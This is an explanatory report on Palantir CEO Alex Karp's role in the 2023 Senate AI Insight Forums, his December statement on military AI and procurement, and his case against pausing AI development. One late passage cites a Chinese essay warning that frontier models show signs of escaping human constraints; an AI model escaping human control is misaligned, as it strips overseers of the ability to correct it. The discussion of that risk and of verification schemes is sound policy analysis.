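# Alex Karp's Statement to the Senate AI Insight Forums (2023)

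## The September 2023 forum and what is known of Karp's part in it

Alex Karp is the co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that makes software governments, armed forces and businesses use to manage and analyse large data sets. In 2023 he advised US senators at two of the nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings on artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted with three colleagues. Karp attended the first forum, on 13 September, and the ninth, on national security, on 6 December.

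The Senate has linked a written statement by Karp only for the December meeting. In May 2024 the four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published an AI policy report, the Senate roadmap. Its appendix lists the participants in each forum and links written statements for 20 of the 21 people at the second forum and all 21 at the ninth, but none for the first. Karp's linked statement, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Karp, 2023), is headed "National Security" and dated 6 December. In it he calls himself a "proud participant in the first meeting this past September".

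Karp may have brought prepared remarks to the September meeting even though the Senate list doesn't link to any. The list leaves out the prepared remarks of at least one guest, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna. IBM gave reporters a preview of what he would tell the senators, and Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) quoted it. The Senate's own links to "Karp's statement" lead to the December text, and nothing in it is evidence of what he told the senators in September.

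### Karp and his company

Karp attended Stanford's law school and earned a doctorate in philosophy at Frankfurt, as he described at Davos in January 2023 in the World Economic Forum's *A Conversation with Alex Karp, CEO of Palantir* (2023). The idea for Palantir came from PayPal, the online payments firm. In an account also published by the World Economic Forum, Karp said a friend proposed turning the system PayPal used to stop cyber criminals into a product and selling it to intelligence services. The CIA became the first client. By 2023 Palantir was also helping Ukraine in its war with Russia and had a large business with private companies.

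Palantir moved quickly into generative AI. In April 2023, Karp announced its Artificial Intelligence Platform in a letter excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO comments on applying AI to warfare*. One of his examples was military, with an intelligence analyst in an allied European country asking the system a question. Civil-liberties groups have for years accused Palantir of building tools that enable government surveillance. According to Fortune (2025), Karp responds that they are attacking a caricature.

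All of this gave Karp a stake in the forums that a university researcher would not have had. The senators he was advising vote on the budgets of some of his largest customers. The same was true of several other guests, and it is no reason to dismiss what he said, but it was a large part of why critics objected to the forums being held behind closed doors.

### Schumer's plan

Schumer announced his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of policy objectives for AI, in June 2023. He thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject and promised a series of forums to run alongside them (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

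"Innovation" had two meanings in the framework. In his prepared speech for the first forum, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer called for both "transformative" innovation, such as new cures or better national defence, and "sustainable" innovation, meaning the tools and laws that make AI systems accountable and secure. Before any guest had spoken, he also raised the rivalry with China that runs through Karp's later text, warning that China was investing heavily and that the United States could fall behind.

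After the general opening session, each of the other eight forums covered one subject: innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security. More than 150 experts took part. Karp, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Eric Fanning, who runs the Aerospace Industries Association, were the only people listed for both the first forum and the national-security forum.

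### Behind closed doors on 13 September

The first forum met in the Kennedy Caucus Room, where senators once held hearings on the Titanic and Watergate. In *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that all 100 senators were invited but the public was not. Miller counted more than 65 senators in attendance, while Schumer said "over 60".

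The hosts had planned a morning and an afternoon session of three hours each. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The 22 speeches should have taken 66 minutes, but Senator John Hickenlooper had sat through more than two hours of them when he spoke to Raw Story on his way out, so the speakers seem to have run well over their time.

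Senators other than the hosts could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected most loudly. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," she told Raw Story, calling the arrangement a "terrible precedent". Two days earlier, in a remark quoted in Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, she had said that the forum let technology companies lobby Congress with nobody to push back. Afterwards she added that senators had learned nothing about where they agreed or disagreed, because they had never got to argue. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away. He wanted the executives to speak under oath, or at least in public.

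Schumer told Kang, whose report first ran in the New York Times, that he had closed the meeting so that the debate would be "unvarnished" and nobody would "play to the press". One reported exchange partly supports him, though sharp exchanges can happen at public hearings too. According to a person in the room, the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji answered Elon Musk's warnings about the end of civilisation by asking about the safety of Tesla's Autopilot, and Musk did not respond. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who was glad she had attended, guessed that the ban on questions was meant to spare the famous guests from being challenged, which is nearly the opposite of Schumer's stated aim.

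Karp's remarks are hard to establish because the forum was private. A Senate subcommittee had held a public hearing on AI the day before, and Tech Policy Press, which publishes Miller's tracker, has a full transcript of it. The sources for the forum are official remarks, comments that guests chose to make to reporters, and leaks. One of the AP's sources asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. Schumer told Kang that later meetings would probably be public, but in December Miller still described the whole series as private.

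### Twenty-two guests or thirty-one

Press reports put the number of participants at 22. The appendix to the hosts' roadmap lists 31, including a second Palantir executive, chief technology officer Shyam Sankar.

The two figures are consistent if the names are grouped by organisation. Nine of the 31 are a second person from a body already on the list, which leaves 22. These include Brad Smith beside Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Nick Clegg beside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a policy adviser from Tesla beside Musk, and Sankar beside Karp. (Bill Gates, long retired from Microsoft, counts separately.) The nine may have been there to stand in for their principals. According to Seddiq's preview, all 22 principals were to attend the morning session under Schumer, and at least a few of the executives would leave in the afternoon, under Rounds, and let their deputies take over.

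If Palantir followed that plan, Karp spoke for the company only in the morning and Sankar took over in the afternoon. Nobody has reported that this happened, and Sankar may instead have sat behind Karp all day.

### What the reports have of Karp

Kang places Karp next to Musk at the crescent-shaped table but reports nothing that Karp said. The AP's fuller account, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023), also includes no remarks from him. Jalonick and O'Brien used attendees' accounts to identify who spoke about what. Musk and Schmidt raised existential risk, meaning the possibility that AI destroys humanity. Zuckerberg talked about open-source models, Gates about feeding the hungry, and Krishna argued against requiring licences for AI developers.

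Schumer's remarks outside the room provide one more piece of weak evidence. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he mentioned that some participants had talked about strengthening national security and defence, but he named no one. Karp is an obvious candidate because of his business and because, as Fortune (2023) reported, he had argued in July against halting AI development. But Schmidt and Fanning were at the same table and had the same interests.

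Schumer asked everyone at the forum whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account every person raised a hand. Senator Maria Cantwell described the same scene to NPR. Karp was among the guests, so unless both senators overlooked someone, he raised his hand too. This is the only view that any witness attributes to him at the forum, and only as part of the group.

Raising his hand committed Karp to very little. Krishna, who had come to oppose licensing, raised his too. Senator Cory Booker told reporters that everybody agreed there should be a regulatory role, and that the difficulty was finding the right one. In the roadmap eight months later, the hosts wrote that all attendees saw a role for government in "fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails", which a person could accept while opposing nearly any particular rule.

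### "Because we're good at it"

DailyAI's *The first AI Insight Forum* (2023), an article on a technology news site, reports that when Karp was asked whether Americans should trust technology companies to keep them safe, he replied, "Yes. Because we're good at it." Of his remarks from that month, this one sounds most like him but has the weakest source. The article does not say who asked the question, where, or how the site got the answer, and the AP, NPR and New York Times reports of the day don't include the remark. The short exchange looks more like an answer to a reporter in a corridor than part of a three-minute speech, but that is a guess.

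DailyAI words the question Karp was answering in two ways, which changes what his reply, "we're good at it", could mean. Early in the article, the question is about keeping Americans safe. In the list of lessons at the end, it is about keeping them safe "from the technology". Palantir's founding business was helping intelligence agencies find dangerous people, so Karp could have given that reply to the first version without having AI in mind at all. As a reply to the second, it amounts to a claim that the industry can be trusted to contain its own products. DailyAI uses the quotation in the second sense, to contrast an optimistic Karp with the worried critics. The quotation alone doesn't settle which he meant, and it is hard to square with his December statement, where he wrote that without proper legal and ethical standards AI's dangers might outweigh its benefits.

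Karp also discussed the Senate meeting on CNBC on 21 September, eight days after the forum. Benzinga's *Live On CNBC, Palantir Technologies CEO Alex Karp Weighs In* (2023), a notice for investors, records the appearance and its subject but none of his words, so it does not show what he thought of the forum.

### The promises Palantir made the day before

Palantir made one public commitment that week, separately from the forum. On 12 September the Biden administration announced that eight more companies had accepted the voluntary commitments on AI safety that seven others had accepted in July. Palantir, IBM and the chip designer Nvidia were among the eight, and their chief executives attended Schumer's forum the next morning.

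The commitments were promises to the White House with no legal force. Miller describes them as ranging from telling users when content is AI-generated to testing systems thoroughly before release. Kang adds security testing by third parties, which is more demanding than the other two because a company must let outsiders look for faults. A company that broke its commitments would not have been fined, but it would have risked embarrassment and perhaps the goodwill of an administration that was also a customer.

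Nobody at the forum proposed further commitments of this kind, and Schumer used the existing ones to argue for legislation. He said afterwards that many companies in the room had joined the White House scheme, but that "rogue companies" would not, and would drag everyone else down to the lowest common denominator. His argument applies even if Palantir and the other fourteen signatories are all as good at safety as Karp's reported answer implies, because a sixteenth company could still skip the testing, release sooner and take their customers.

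## The written statement of December 2023

Karp returned to the Senate on 6 December for the last of the nine forums, which was about his own industry. Miller thought it was perhaps the least balanced of the series. The 21 guests included two civil-liberties groups and one trade union, and most of the rest came from the technology and defence industries. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, said he would begin with innovation and competition with the Chinese government. He put his first questions to Eric Schmidt and, by Miller's count, mentioned China eight times in about 450 words.

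Reports from the room say as little about Karp as the September ones did, but this time he left a text.

### Three truths and three principles

Karp opens with three "truths": AI can greatly improve how people, companies and states reach their goals; without proper laws and ethical standards, its dangers may outweigh its benefits; and if the United States and its allies do not lead in both building and governing AI, their adversaries will. He concludes that the United States cannot pause its work on AI. He adds that it should pursue military AI whatever its rivals do, because the technology would make American forces readier and more effective.

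Karp then sets out three general principles. The first is to put people first. He writes that AI should benefit humanity and "empower, not replace, human decision-making". He qualifies this with "to the greatest extent possible", which leaves room for systems that do replace human decision-making.

His second principle is that a model is only as good as the data and computing systems it relies on. He says an organisation has to digitise its records, link them, control who sees what and keep the whole system up to date, or the AI "decays rapidly". Many people who don't sell such systems would agree, but the principle also describes Palantir's product. Karp's list of requirements includes "interoperable ontologies", and "ontology" is Palantir's name for the layer of its software that ties a customer's data to real people, places and equipment.

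The third principle is regulation by sector. Karp accepts that some general rules may be necessary but thinks they will be far from enough, because the risks of AI depend on where people use it. He wants those who know each industry best to help write its standards.

He then lists possible uses of AI in defence: translating between allies in real time, spotting unusual ship movements, predicting when equipment will need repair, and speeding up the declassification reviews that delay intelligence sharing. Language models would let staff query complicated software in plain English. Better information might also spare civilians and help investigators look into possible war crimes.

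### Oversight and money

Karp's first recommendation is human oversight. He writes that everyone involved must "reaffirm" the need for it to protect privacy, civil liberties and personal safety, but he asks Congress for no law, budget or office to secure it. The recommendation would require little change from Palantir, whose software mostly serves analysts and commanders who make the decisions themselves. A strict rule on human control would restrict Palantir less than makers of autonomous drones such as Anduril and Shield AI, each of which had a co-founder at the forum.

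Karp's second recommendation is that the Pentagon spend more on AI. It had requested $842 billion for fiscal 2024, of which it labelled $1.8 billion, or about 0.2%, as AI. Karp proposes 1%, or $8.42 billion, an increase of $6.6 billion a year. He gave the same target to a reporter that day, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. He doesn't explain why he chose 1%. He says the money should go to "the most advanced forms of commercial software available", which is the kind of product Palantir sells.

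Karp's arithmetic is right, and both numbers come from the Pentagon, but it is unclear exactly what the $1.8 billion covers. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023) describes it in one sentence, which includes workforce development and data management and modernisation across the department as well as AI tools. The figure appears on a slide about the research and development budget, and Elkind (2023), in *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’*, reported that it was part of that budget. If so, Karp divided a research figure by a total that includes soldiers' pay and aircraft carriers. The $1.8 billion was 1.2% of the $145 billion research request.

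The Department of Defense's *President’s Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023), which covers information technology and cyber activities, gives a lower figure for AI of $941 million. According to a note in the document, the department's total for AI also includes AI embedded in other systems, which the technology budget does not capture. If the $1.8 billion is that total, nearly half of it was for embedded AI.

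The Pentagon's own inventory of its AI activities left out classified work, and the department had no overall plan for completing the inventory, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department produced a plan only after an executive order of October 2023, months after the budget request. When it asked for $1.8 billion again the following year, officials could not immediately say everything the sum included, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal 2025* (2024).

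Outsiders who count differently get a far larger number. The market-research firm Deltek searched the budget documents for keywords and, in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*, reported $20.9 billion of AI-related programmes in fiscal 2025, only $25 million more than in 2024. That would put the 2024 share at about 2.5%, well above Karp's target of 1%. The figure is surely too high, since a keyword can pull in a whole programme in which AI plays a small part. Still, the target means little until somebody settles what counts as AI, and the Pentagon could get part of the way there by relabelling what it already buys.

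Karp doesn't mention a GAO warning, reported by Breaking Defense (2023), that without guidance on acquiring AI, the Pentagon risked buying technology that did not fit each service's needs.

### Testing in realistic exercises

Karp's third recommendation is to test AI repeatedly under realistic conditions and update it based on the results. He wants Congress to fund "field-to-learn" experiments that bring engineers, ethicists, policymakers and users together. His example is the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had recently revived. The exercises relate to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect the sensors, weapons and networks of all the armed services. The Pentagon's fiscal 2024 request for that plan was $1.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*.

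This is probably the least controversial item on the list. Allen made much the same argument in *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, drawing on his time as director of strategy at the Pentagon's former AI centre. He complained that budget and staffing rules kept the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, from giving developers the feedback and data they needed.

Karp takes the experiments as proof that commercial products can already do the job, and he asks Congress to give the commands more money and authority to buy and adapt such products themselves. That would give Palantir more customers with their own budgets.

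### From a duty to look to a duty to buy

The fourth recommendation would change procurement law, and Palantir has a history with the law in question.

Federal agencies must already prefer commercial products. The rule dates from the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, and the Pentagon's version is now in section 3453 of title 10 of the US Code. Before paying a contractor to develop something new, the Pentagon must research the market and determine whether an existing commercial product could meet its needs, with modifications if necessary. It must also write its requirements, as far as practicable, so that sellers of commercial products can compete. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, provides simpler procedures for buying commercial products, closer to those of an ordinary sale. An agency may still build its own product if proper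 market research finds nothing suitable.

Palantir sued the Army under this rule. The Army wanted a contractor to develop a new version of its Distributed Common Ground System, which soldiers use to collect and analyse intelligence. Palantir already sold software that it thought could do the work, but the Army had asked for bids to develop a system, not for finished products. In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2016), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Army had not properly determined, as the rule required, whether a commercial product would meet its needs. The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had done so. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the ruling in 2018. Neither court ordered the Army to buy anything from Palantir, though the company later won a competition for part of the system.

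Karp proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to buy from a commercial provider whenever AI software is the "core capability" of a purchase and a commercial solution is available. In the preceding sentence, he says only that the Pentagon should give "due consideration" to commercial products when they are cheaper and faster to obtain than software the government already owns. The proposed requirement omits the conditions about cost and speed. Read literally, it would apply even to a commercial product that was more expensive and slower to obtain than the government's own software.

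A statute would presumably define "available" more carefully, but the change would still be large. In 2016 Palantir had to show that the Army had skipped a required step, while under Karp's rule it could have argued that the Army had no right to develop its own system.

He also wants Congress to require that software come from companies whose main expertise is software. These firms could act as "software primes", holding the main contract for a system and integrating other suppliers' parts, a job that has usually gone to makers of aircraft, missiles and other hardware. Palantir is an obvious candidate. Karp says the Pentagon could save billions by not repeating research that private investors have already paid for, but he cites no estimate. Investors expect to recover that money through the price, which a seller can more easily raise when it knows the customer is not allowed to build an alternative.

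### Help for start-ups

Karp's last recommendation is that start-ups hand the most laborious parts of security approval to established companies and reach government customers through those companies' existing approvals. Software needs security approval before an agency can use it. Cloud services usually need it under FedRAMP, the government-wide programme, and for the Pentagon they also need an Impact Level, which depends on how sensitive the data are. Getting approved is slow and expensive, and Karp argues plausibly that this keeps out small firms with good products.

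Palantir sells this service under the name FedStart. A start-up runs its product inside an environment that Palantir has already had accredited, and so avoids much of the work of building one. This can help the start-up a lot, but it also makes it dependent on a larger company that may compete with it, and Palantir gets paid for a way round a government bottleneck. Congress could instead have made accreditation cheaper and faster, which would have helped the same start-ups without that dependence. Karp offers his idea as only "one way" to solve the problem and does not discuss others.

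He ends with an appeal to technology executives who are wary of working with the government. He writes that they owe their success to the country and should reconsider.

### The case for the proposals, whoever profits

Every recommendation that would cost money or change a rule would bring Palantir business. That is a reason to check them, but they could still be right. People who had run military AI for the government supported much of the same programme.

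Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, had led both Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to use AI, and the department's Joint AI Center. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, Shanahan (2023) called for substantially more AI funding and a "commercial first" approach with limited exceptions. He argued that the Pentagon should adapt what industry has rather than try to recreate it. He also thought the Pentagon would never use AI on a large scale without modernising its data and computing systems, which is Karp's second principle. Allen described operations centres full of one-of-a-kind computers that could not easily share data, because each weapons programme had supplied its own.

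Together, these points make a good argument. Private companies lead in AI and improve their products quickly, so a custom system may be out of date before the Pentagon finishes it. A commercial product already exists, so officials can try it before they commit to buying it. If it works, the seller's profit is an ordinary cost of getting something useful. Palantir would not be the only company to gain, since Microsoft, Anduril and Scale AI could compete for the same money.

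But neither former official went as far as Karp. Shanahan wanted the armed services to show that their funding requests matched the Pentagon's strategy. Allen wanted the Pentagon to build more shared infrastructure modeled on Platform One, a software platform that the Air Force runs itself. Their experience supports buying more commercial AI, and more AI generally, but not taking away the Pentagon's choice.

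### The three critics in the room

The two civil-liberties groups were more concerned with the rules for using the software than with who sold it. The 2022 Advancing American AI Act exempted intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from keeping inventories of its AI uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added an exception for "national security systems", and the White House budget office repeated these exemptions in its draft rules for federal agencies. Patel (2023), in *Statement of Faiza Patel*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, explained how the exemptions together left the most secret systems without public listing, review by the new chief AI officers, or the minimum tests for accuracy and fairness that other agencies would have to run. She asked Congress to apply the same principles to national security systems and to set up independent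 oversight.

Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called this a "two-tiered approach". He would have allowed exceptions only for specific uses, where a national security need strictly justified them (Toomey, 2023, *Statement of Patrick Toomey*). He pointed out that use of the Pentagon's newly published toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary.

Karp's principle of regulation by sector works only if each sector has rules, but in his own sector lawmakers had mostly written exemptions, which he never mentions. He could have endorsed the ACLU's request without giving up any of his five recommendations.

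Patel and Toomey also gave reasons to doubt that human oversight is much of a safeguard by itself. Patel described the FBI's facial recognition system, which returns up to 50 possible matches for an agent to sort through. The bureau had not tested how often the system picked out the wrong people, reasoning that it produced only leads and so could not produce false positives. Toomey noted that human reviewers tend to trust a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Their examples come from policing and border control, but an intelligence analyst reviewing a list of possible military targets has a similar job with less time to do it.

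Matthew Biggs, president of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers, objected to the spending and the outsourcing. His union represents about 90,000 workers, including civilian employees of the Navy and the Army Corps of Engineers, so he had a stake in the issue. Biggs (2023), in *Statement of Matthew Biggs*, argued that the Pentagon had already contracted out so much essential work that it struggled to supervise its contractors. Once the government loses such expertise, he wrote, "it is gone for good". He wanted to ban replacing government staff with contractors' AI in inherently governmental work. His main example was an Army Corps plan to run hydroelectric dams remotely from a central site, which he thought would invite cyberattacks.

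Biggs's point about supervision has some outside support. A GAO review found that the Pentagon could not fully identify everyone in its AI workforce, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce*. A department in that position would have trouble judging a software prime's work or knowing when to replace the contractor.

When other guests urged the government to make "big bets" on AI, Biggs reminded them that they were talking about "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars" for something nobody was yet sure about. He told Miller that such spending needed strict oversight. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, described the meeting to Miller in milder terms. She said nobody wanted to adopt AI carelessly, and the question was how to expand its use responsibly but fast. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) then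 listed "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry" among the points of consensus. Most of the participants did agree with that, but most were also in the defence AI industry or close to it.

### What Karp leaves out

Karp says almost nothing about autonomous weapons, mentioning weapons systems only as something AI could improve. The Pentagon had updated its policy on autonomous weapons earlier that year, and Shanahan wrote that AI systems might one day use weapons under conditions set by humans. Karp does not specify whether "human oversight" means that a person approves each strike or only that a person switched the system on.

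He also leaves out the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. The omission is partly excusable because the senators had held a separate forum on that subject the same morning, and Karp was not a guest. But he refers to AI's "inherent dangers" and "inherent risks" without describing any of them. He does not mention talks with China either. Shanahan, who was just as keen on military AI, recommended such talks because he feared that mutual suspicion would push both countries to field unsafe systems.

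Karp gives no test for when a system is too dangerous to use, the omission that matters most for his own proposals. He wants exercises that make AI work better, but he does not say what result should keep a product out of service or who would decide. Shanahan set no threshold either, though he insisted on testing throughout a system's life, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. Existing law lets the Pentagon turn down a commercial product it does not trust and develop something else. If Congress required it to buy whatever was available, it would need a legal ground for refusing, and Karp does not propose one.

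## The argument against slowing AI, from 2023 to 2026

Karp told the senators in December 2023 that the United States could not pause AI, which he had been saying in public since the spring. He was answering an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. The letter asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. By June the letter had more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Newsio (2023).

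The letter called for a narrower pause than the word suggests. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models, and armies could keep buying them. The pause would have required nothing of Palantir, which builds software around other companies' models and does not train models of that size. The letter also did not call for the United States to stop alone.

### Karp's replies in 2023

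Karp's earliest known response to the idea of slowing AI was also his most sympathetic. In an April interview in *The leading light in Kyiv's fight against war crimes* (Wright, 2023), he said that if the West had no adversaries he would be "the first person arguing for a pause" and might even try to prevent people from building the technology, "but we're not living in that world."

Karp was ruder in June, when he told BBC radio that only people with "no products" wanted a pause, according to the BBC's *Stay ahead in AI race, tech boss urges West*. This may be true of Musk, who was setting up his own AI company, but it does not describe the signatories as a whole. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who were not developing rival chatbots. Karp made a better argument in a passage that TVC News reprinted, where he said that the race would not stop if the West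 slowed down, because its adversaries could not risk leaving it with the advantage.

In July 2023, Karp argued against slowing AI in a New York Times essay that compared it to nuclear weapons. He wrote that fears about AI were "not unjustified", but that the United States was in an arms race and hesitation over military uses would "be punished". In *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, Meyer (2023) warned readers to allow for the self-interest of people who call for closer ties between the technology industry and the military, and noted that there was no conclusive public evidence of how fast China's military AI was advancing.

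The December statement added the claim that a pause was impossible as well as unwise. Karp called it unwise because America's adversaries "do not share our reservations", but he gave no reason why it was impossible. If he meant that Washington couldn't stop American companies, he was probably wrong, since only a handful of them could train a model larger than GPT-4 and all of them had to obey American law. If he meant that nobody could stop the whole world, he needed an argument about international agreements, and the statement doesn't contain one.

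Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had testified to a Senate subcommittee four weeks after the letter. His written *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (Sankar, 2023) is as urgent as Karp's replies ("Time is not on our side") and makes the same comparison with the atomic bomb, but it never mentions the letter or a pause. Sankar wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, which is a different question from whether the labs should train bigger models.

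### The argument in five steps

Karp has never set out his reasoning formally. Put together from his interviews and the December statement, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large military and economic advantage, and will set the rules for everyone else.
2. If the United States paused, its adversaries would carry on.
3. They would then catch up with it or overtake it.
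4. Living under their lead would be worse than living with the dangers of AI built in a race.
5. No agreement could reliably make the adversaries pause as well.

So the United States should not pause. Without the last step, the argument shows only that it should not pause alone.

Karp said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo that either the United States or China will be "the dominant player", and that Americans will have far fewer rights if it is China. In March 2026 he told TBPN, a technology talk show, that "us or them" would decide the world order.

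Even if that is right, the lead a pause would put at risk is in training larger models, which is all the letter would have stopped. Nearly all the military benefits that Karp described to the senators come from using AI. Sankar testified that the Pentagon still made the vast majority of its operational and strategic decisions from scattered slides, emails and documents. It could have spent the six months installing existing models and still had plenty left to do.

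Karp has since drawn the same distinction. IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026) reports that, in a conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, he said the United States had "an enormous advantage of production" but struggled to get people to adopt AI. A pause would slow production, where by his account the country is far ahead. Pausing would still be risky, because better models eventually become better military tools, but a short pause would set the armed forces back less than his arms-race language implies.

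### How far behind is China?

In 2023 a signatory could reasonably answer that China would not overtake the West in six months. O'Callahan (2023) thought China very unlikely to do so, because Western-aligned countries led in training large models, controlled the supply of the most powerful chips, and had most of the best researchers. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to move carefully because it dislikes social disruption.

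The American lead now looks too short for that answer to hold. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If the United States had paused alone for six months, Chinese developers could have closed the whole gap on Raschka's measure and most of it on Epoch's.

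Both estimates leave out unreleased models, and American labs have stronger ones in reserve. Catching up is also easier than overtaking. Chinese developers train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an American official considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed, though two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China would catch up during an American pause but would then have no better models to copy.

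Karp's prediction that China would catch up is therefore better supported than when he first made it. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to support his prediction that China would go on to dominate.

### When racing is the best reply

Whether the United States should still race depends on how dangerous the race itself is. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose at first that AI carries no danger of its own. If its rival pauses, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, those scores fall to 2 and 0. The rival's scores mirror these, so each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

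Now suppose that each country that races creates some risk of a disaster that would hurt both, such as losing control of an AI system. Subtract the expected cost of that risk from both countries' scores, once if one of them races and twice if both do. The American scores become:

| Cost of the risk from each racing country | US races, rival pauses | Both pause | Both race | US pauses, rival races | Best choice for the US |
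|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 | Race only if the rival races |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −4 | −3 | Pause whatever the rival does |

When the cost is below 1, the United States gains by racing even if its rival has stopped. Between 1 and 2, it would rather pause if the rival pauses, but it would still race if the rival races. Above 2, it should stop even if the rival keeps racing, because a second racer adds more danger than the benefits of racing could offset.

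Karp's case against a unilateral pause works in the top two rows but fails in the bottom one, where being ahead doesn't protect a country from the disaster. People who sign letters about human extinction tend to think they are in the bottom row. When Karp called AI "clearly a dangerous technology" on TBPN, he went on to explain that it would take people's jobs and turn them against the industry. A country might sensibly accept that danger to stay ahead of China. Much of the disagreement about pausing comes from people having different dangers in mind.

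A joint pause scores much higher than a joint race in every row, partly because the starting numbers assume that two countries do better if both pause than if both race. Someone who expects AI's benefits to outweigh all the harms of racing would reverse that assumption and would have no reason to want an agreement.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

The letter asked for a pause that was verifiable and included everyone important, so Karp's argument against it depends on his last step, that no agreement could reliably hold. He has shown little interest in seeking one. Benzinga's *Palantir CEO, Alex Karp, Criticizes UK's Decision to Invite China* reported that in October 2023 he said he would not have invited China to the British government's AI summit because the world was in an arms race.

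In the top row of the table, each country would gain by cheating on a joint pause, so neither could rely on the other's promise. But even imperfect inspections could deter cheating. A country that keeps the agreement scores 3. One that cheats scores 3.5 if its rival fails to notice, and 1 if the rival notices and starts racing too. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in five. That chance would have to be higher to deter cheating if inspectors might discover it too late for the rival to recover. In the middle row, neither country wants to cheat on a rival that keeps the agreement, so inspectors need only reassure each that the other has stopped.

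Researchers have worked out what inspectors might check. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and come from few suppliers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could check that the records and snapshots matched. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a large run.

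Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent verification methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They also warned that many of the technologies still had to be built or seriously tested. It is therefore too strong to call a verified pause impossible, but governments do not yet have the equipment to carry one out.

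It would also need a willing partner, and there is new evidence against Karp's claim that America's adversaries do not share its reservations. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk used in such an authoritative outlet.

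The essay is not an offer to negotiate, and China's leaders could believe all of it and still race to develop AI, as several American companies do. But a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to want limits, so American diplomats could test whether China is willing to negotiate them.

O'Callahan considered the objection that even if the labs paused together, chips and algorithms would keep improving, so the next large model would be a sudden jump in capability. He doubted that this would outweigh the benefits. The objection would matter more the longer a pause lasted.

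### "If we didn't have adversaries"

Karp said that without adversaries he "would be very in favor of pausing this technology completely". *Palantir CEO's Stark Warning* (2026), a machine-written news page from gentic.news, reported this in March 2026 as a striking admission, but he had told Wright almost the same thing three years earlier.

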